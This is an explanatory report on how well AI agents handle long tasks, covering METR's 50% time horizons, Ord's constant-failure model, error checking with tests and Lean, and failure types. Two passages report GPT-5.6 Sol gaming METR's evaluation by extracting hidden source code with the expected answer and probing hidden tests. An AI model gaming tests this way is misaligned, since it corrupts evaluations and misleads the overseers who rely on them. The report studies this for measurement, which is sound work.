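The best-known measure of how well AI agents handle long tasks is the 50% time horizon, developed by the evaluation organisation METR. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to each agent's results and finds where the predicted success rate crosses 50%.

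This measure resembles the horizon length in earlier sections but counts human hours instead of steps, and the two can differ greatly. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write code in one go and have less to look up. METR also wouldn't count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, since many workers could divide them.

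At two seconds per move, a person would need about 18 hours to write out the 32,767 moves that solve Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. But METR generally gives people the same tools as the agents, so a programmer would write a six-line program instead, and METR would count the puzzle as a task of a few minutes.

### The latest measurements

| Model | METR's estimate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
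| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a work week |

The recent figures are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The interval is wide because the model could already do nearly everything in the test set. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for just 5 of those, so the other 26 times were estimates.

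Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol created another problem. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) got 11.3 hours when it counted such attempts as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

The November figure comes from an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The new test set has longer tasks, but most of its human completion times are also estimates.

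The growth rate of AI agents' time horizons is better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in those human times as large as the differences between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

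Agents seem able to complete such long tasks largely because they can write out their reasoning and use tools. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives the same model a time horizon of probably 15 to 40 minutes when it answers without a chain of thought. That test used a different set of tasks, so the comparison with a work week is rough.

### Does a constant failure rate fit?

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human working time, much as radioactive atoms decay at a constant rate. If h is an agent's 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is then

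2^(−t/h).

This is the compounding-error formula with minutes in place of steps. An agent with a 40-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 13 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 35 minutes. The model is attractive because it estimates horizons at high reliability, which METR doesn't measure. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

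METR's results for GPT-5 fit this half-life model badly. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. Under the model, with a half-life of 2 hours 17 minutes, the chance of six successes would be under 7% even for the shortest of these tasks, and the chance of six failures would be under 5% even for the longest.

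So whether GPT-5 succeeds depends much more on which task it gets than on luck during the run. The constant rate could still hold if it differed greatly from task to task, but then a task's length would no longer predict an agent's chances well. Trying again also probably won't help with the tasks that the agent always fails.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another mismatch between Ord's model and METR's data on 26 models. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, while outside that range difficulty rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the human time. Ord's model predicts that an agent with a 30-minute half-life will succeed on 93% of 3-minute tasks but only 50% of 30-minute tasks. Errors in the human times and METR's choice of tasks could each have flattened the curve somewhat.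 Ord's formula may still be a useful approximation for averages, but it doesn't describe individual runs well.

### Why agents get further than their error rate suggests

Under the formula p^t, a run fails at its first wrong step, but agents often make wrong steps and still succeed. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people label all 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs by five models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5. The successful customer-service conversations among these runs averaged 12.6 steps, and 8% of those steps were wrong, or about one per run. If every wrong step made the run fail and errors were independent, an agent with that error rate would complete only about 35% of runs of that length.

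Whether an agent can recover from a mistake depends on whether it can undo the action. It can restore a file it has edited badly, but Fan and colleagues point out that it can't take back an email. Similarly, a model solving Tower of Hanoi can't take back a move once it has written it in its final list.

An agent can also use software to detect its mistakes. A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, and a test compares a program's result with the correct one. Suppose an agent gets each part of a project right 90% of the time, and tests accept every correct part and 1% of the faulty ones. If the agent redoes each rejected part until one passes, about 99.9% of accepted parts will be right. A project with 100 parts then has a 90% chance of containing no faults, compared with 0.003% without tests. Real tests may miss far more faults, but this invented example shows why an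 agent doesn't need near-perfect accuracy on each attempt.

Tests for long agent tasks need to be hard to cheat, because a test that an agent can get around no longer gives it a reason to find its mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, sometimes put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the hidden tests contained.

Files help preserve state, since a program saved on disk stays exactly as the agent left it, however much text has since passed through the context. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extended this to the state of the whole task. A model acting as manager keeps a record of what is finished and what remains, and sets one subtask at a time. A second model call, with a fresh context, does the work. A third inspects the result but cannot change it. The manager marks a requirement as complete only if the inspection supports it.

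In this system, a model decides what to record, whereas in MAKER programmers specified the state in advance. With the system, Qwen 3.7-Plus completed 80.7% of the tasks in WeaveBench, a set of computer tasks that span several kinds of interface, compared with 51.8% in an ordinary agent loop. The gain was smaller on another set of command-line tasks, from 69.7% to 77.2%. On OSWorld 2.0, a set of desktop tasks, the system completed only 8.3%, up from 2.8%, so good records apparently aren't enough when the tasks are too hard.

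For repetitive work, such as renaming 10,000 files, an agent can also write a script, with the advantages described in the previous section.

### A proof of 17 million lines

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is an extreme case of long, exact output. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found the proof with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but told Zvi Mowshowitz's readers in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was published on November 20, 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the communities behind Lean and its library Mathlib certified it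 as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Without checking, an author would need an error rate of about one in 25 million lines to have an even chance of getting every line right. No model in the experiments described earlier came close to that accuracy. Lean's checker rejects a mistaken step, so the step has to be tried again but doesn't ruin the proof. The finished text therefore shows what a mathematician, a model and a checker can produce together, but not how many wrong steps came up along the way.

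Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, so people still have to read the statement and its definitions, which is far less work than reading 17 million lines.

The number of lines in a proof is a poor guide to how hard the theorem is to prove. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports that computer checks confirmed the result and that a later version of the proof has 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length.

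### Planning, execution and misreading

When agents fail at long tasks, the cause is often a poor plan or a lost requirement. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 3,100 runs on tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. It lengthened tasks by adding necessary steps or joining several tasks together. Success rates held steady or declined slowly at first and then dropped sharply, whereas a constant error rate per step would have caused the largest drop at the beginning. Success on web tasks collapsed after very few additions, while database and operating-system tasks could be lengthened further before it did. The agents used GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, both from 2025, so newer agents would probably get further.

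Wang and colleagues sorted the failures into seven types, including these:

| Type of failure | Example | In this report's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Planning error | Deleting a backup before the data transfer is complete | Planning |
| Forgetting | Filtering for new products, then adding a renewed one to the cart | Execution, because part of the state is lost |
| Instruction error | Putting a block in the matching bowl when told to use a mismatching one | Misreading |

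They conclude that planning errors and forgetting dominate as tasks get longer. This shift is less well documented than the drop in success, because their main text breaks failures down by type of environment, not by task length. A language model assigned most of the failure labels. It agreed well with one person on 40 runs, but two experts agreed with each other less well, so the boundaries between the failure types are somewhat blurred.

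Fan and colleagues found that agents tend to fail at different points depending on the task. Agents answering questions tended to fail early, through faulty reasoning or a badly formatted answer. These are mostly planning and formatting problems. In tasks with many tool calls, agents tended to fail later, by breaking a rule they had been given. This is usually an execution error, unless the agent misunderstood the rule.

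The researchers also argue that runs fail because mistakes accumulate, since failed runs contain many wrong steps. Their labelling makes this hard to judge, because the annotators marked every later step that depended on a mistake as wrong. A single bad decision could therefore lead to a long series of steps marked wrong.

*ExeWorldBench* (Peng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing programs that build moving machines in the 3D software Blender, some with as many as 13 stages. Many of the first programs crashed. After GPT-6 Astra repaired the technical errors without changing the intended design, most programs ran, but the machines' scores improved only modestly. The remaining faults came from models misreading the picture of the machine or designing the parts badly, and a low score could come from either. They were not execution errors by the models, because Blender carried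 out the programs.

### Work without a reliable check

A script can't fully take over some kinds of work, such as customer service under a company's policy. Whether a rule applies depends on what the customer writes, and the agent has to keep applying the policy throughout the conversation. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, the agent accepted a customer's claim without using a tool to verify it.

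Their data include 250 runs from τ²-Bench, a benchmark of such conversations. The shares they report for successful and failed runs imply these success rates:

| Steps taken by the agent | Runs | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 8 | 23 | 48% |
| 8 to 15 | 173 | 55% |
| 16 or more | 54 | 35% |

Only the longest runs did clearly worse. This is weak evidence that length causes failure, because harder requests take more steps, and an agent that has gone wrong may keep going for longer. A better test would give agents the same request after conversations of different lengths. Wang and colleagues describe one incident that is consistent with length causing failure. An email agent had instructions never to answer messages from outside the company. After hundreds of routine exchanges, it answered a polite outside message, even though the instruction was still in its context.

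Work that depends on judgment is even harder to check. For the November update, METR asked models to design AI evaluations that its staff could use, and according to Faisal, none was good enough. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. The models failed mainly at deciding what a good result would be, so more reliable execution wouldn't fix this.

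Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate how long a task models can complete with 80% reliability in real work inside the companies. The estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some of the gap may come from the choice of tasks, since the companies' staff probably give models different work from the tasks METR tests. But a gap that large is a good reason not to assume that a model with a time horizon of a week can do a week of ordinary office work.
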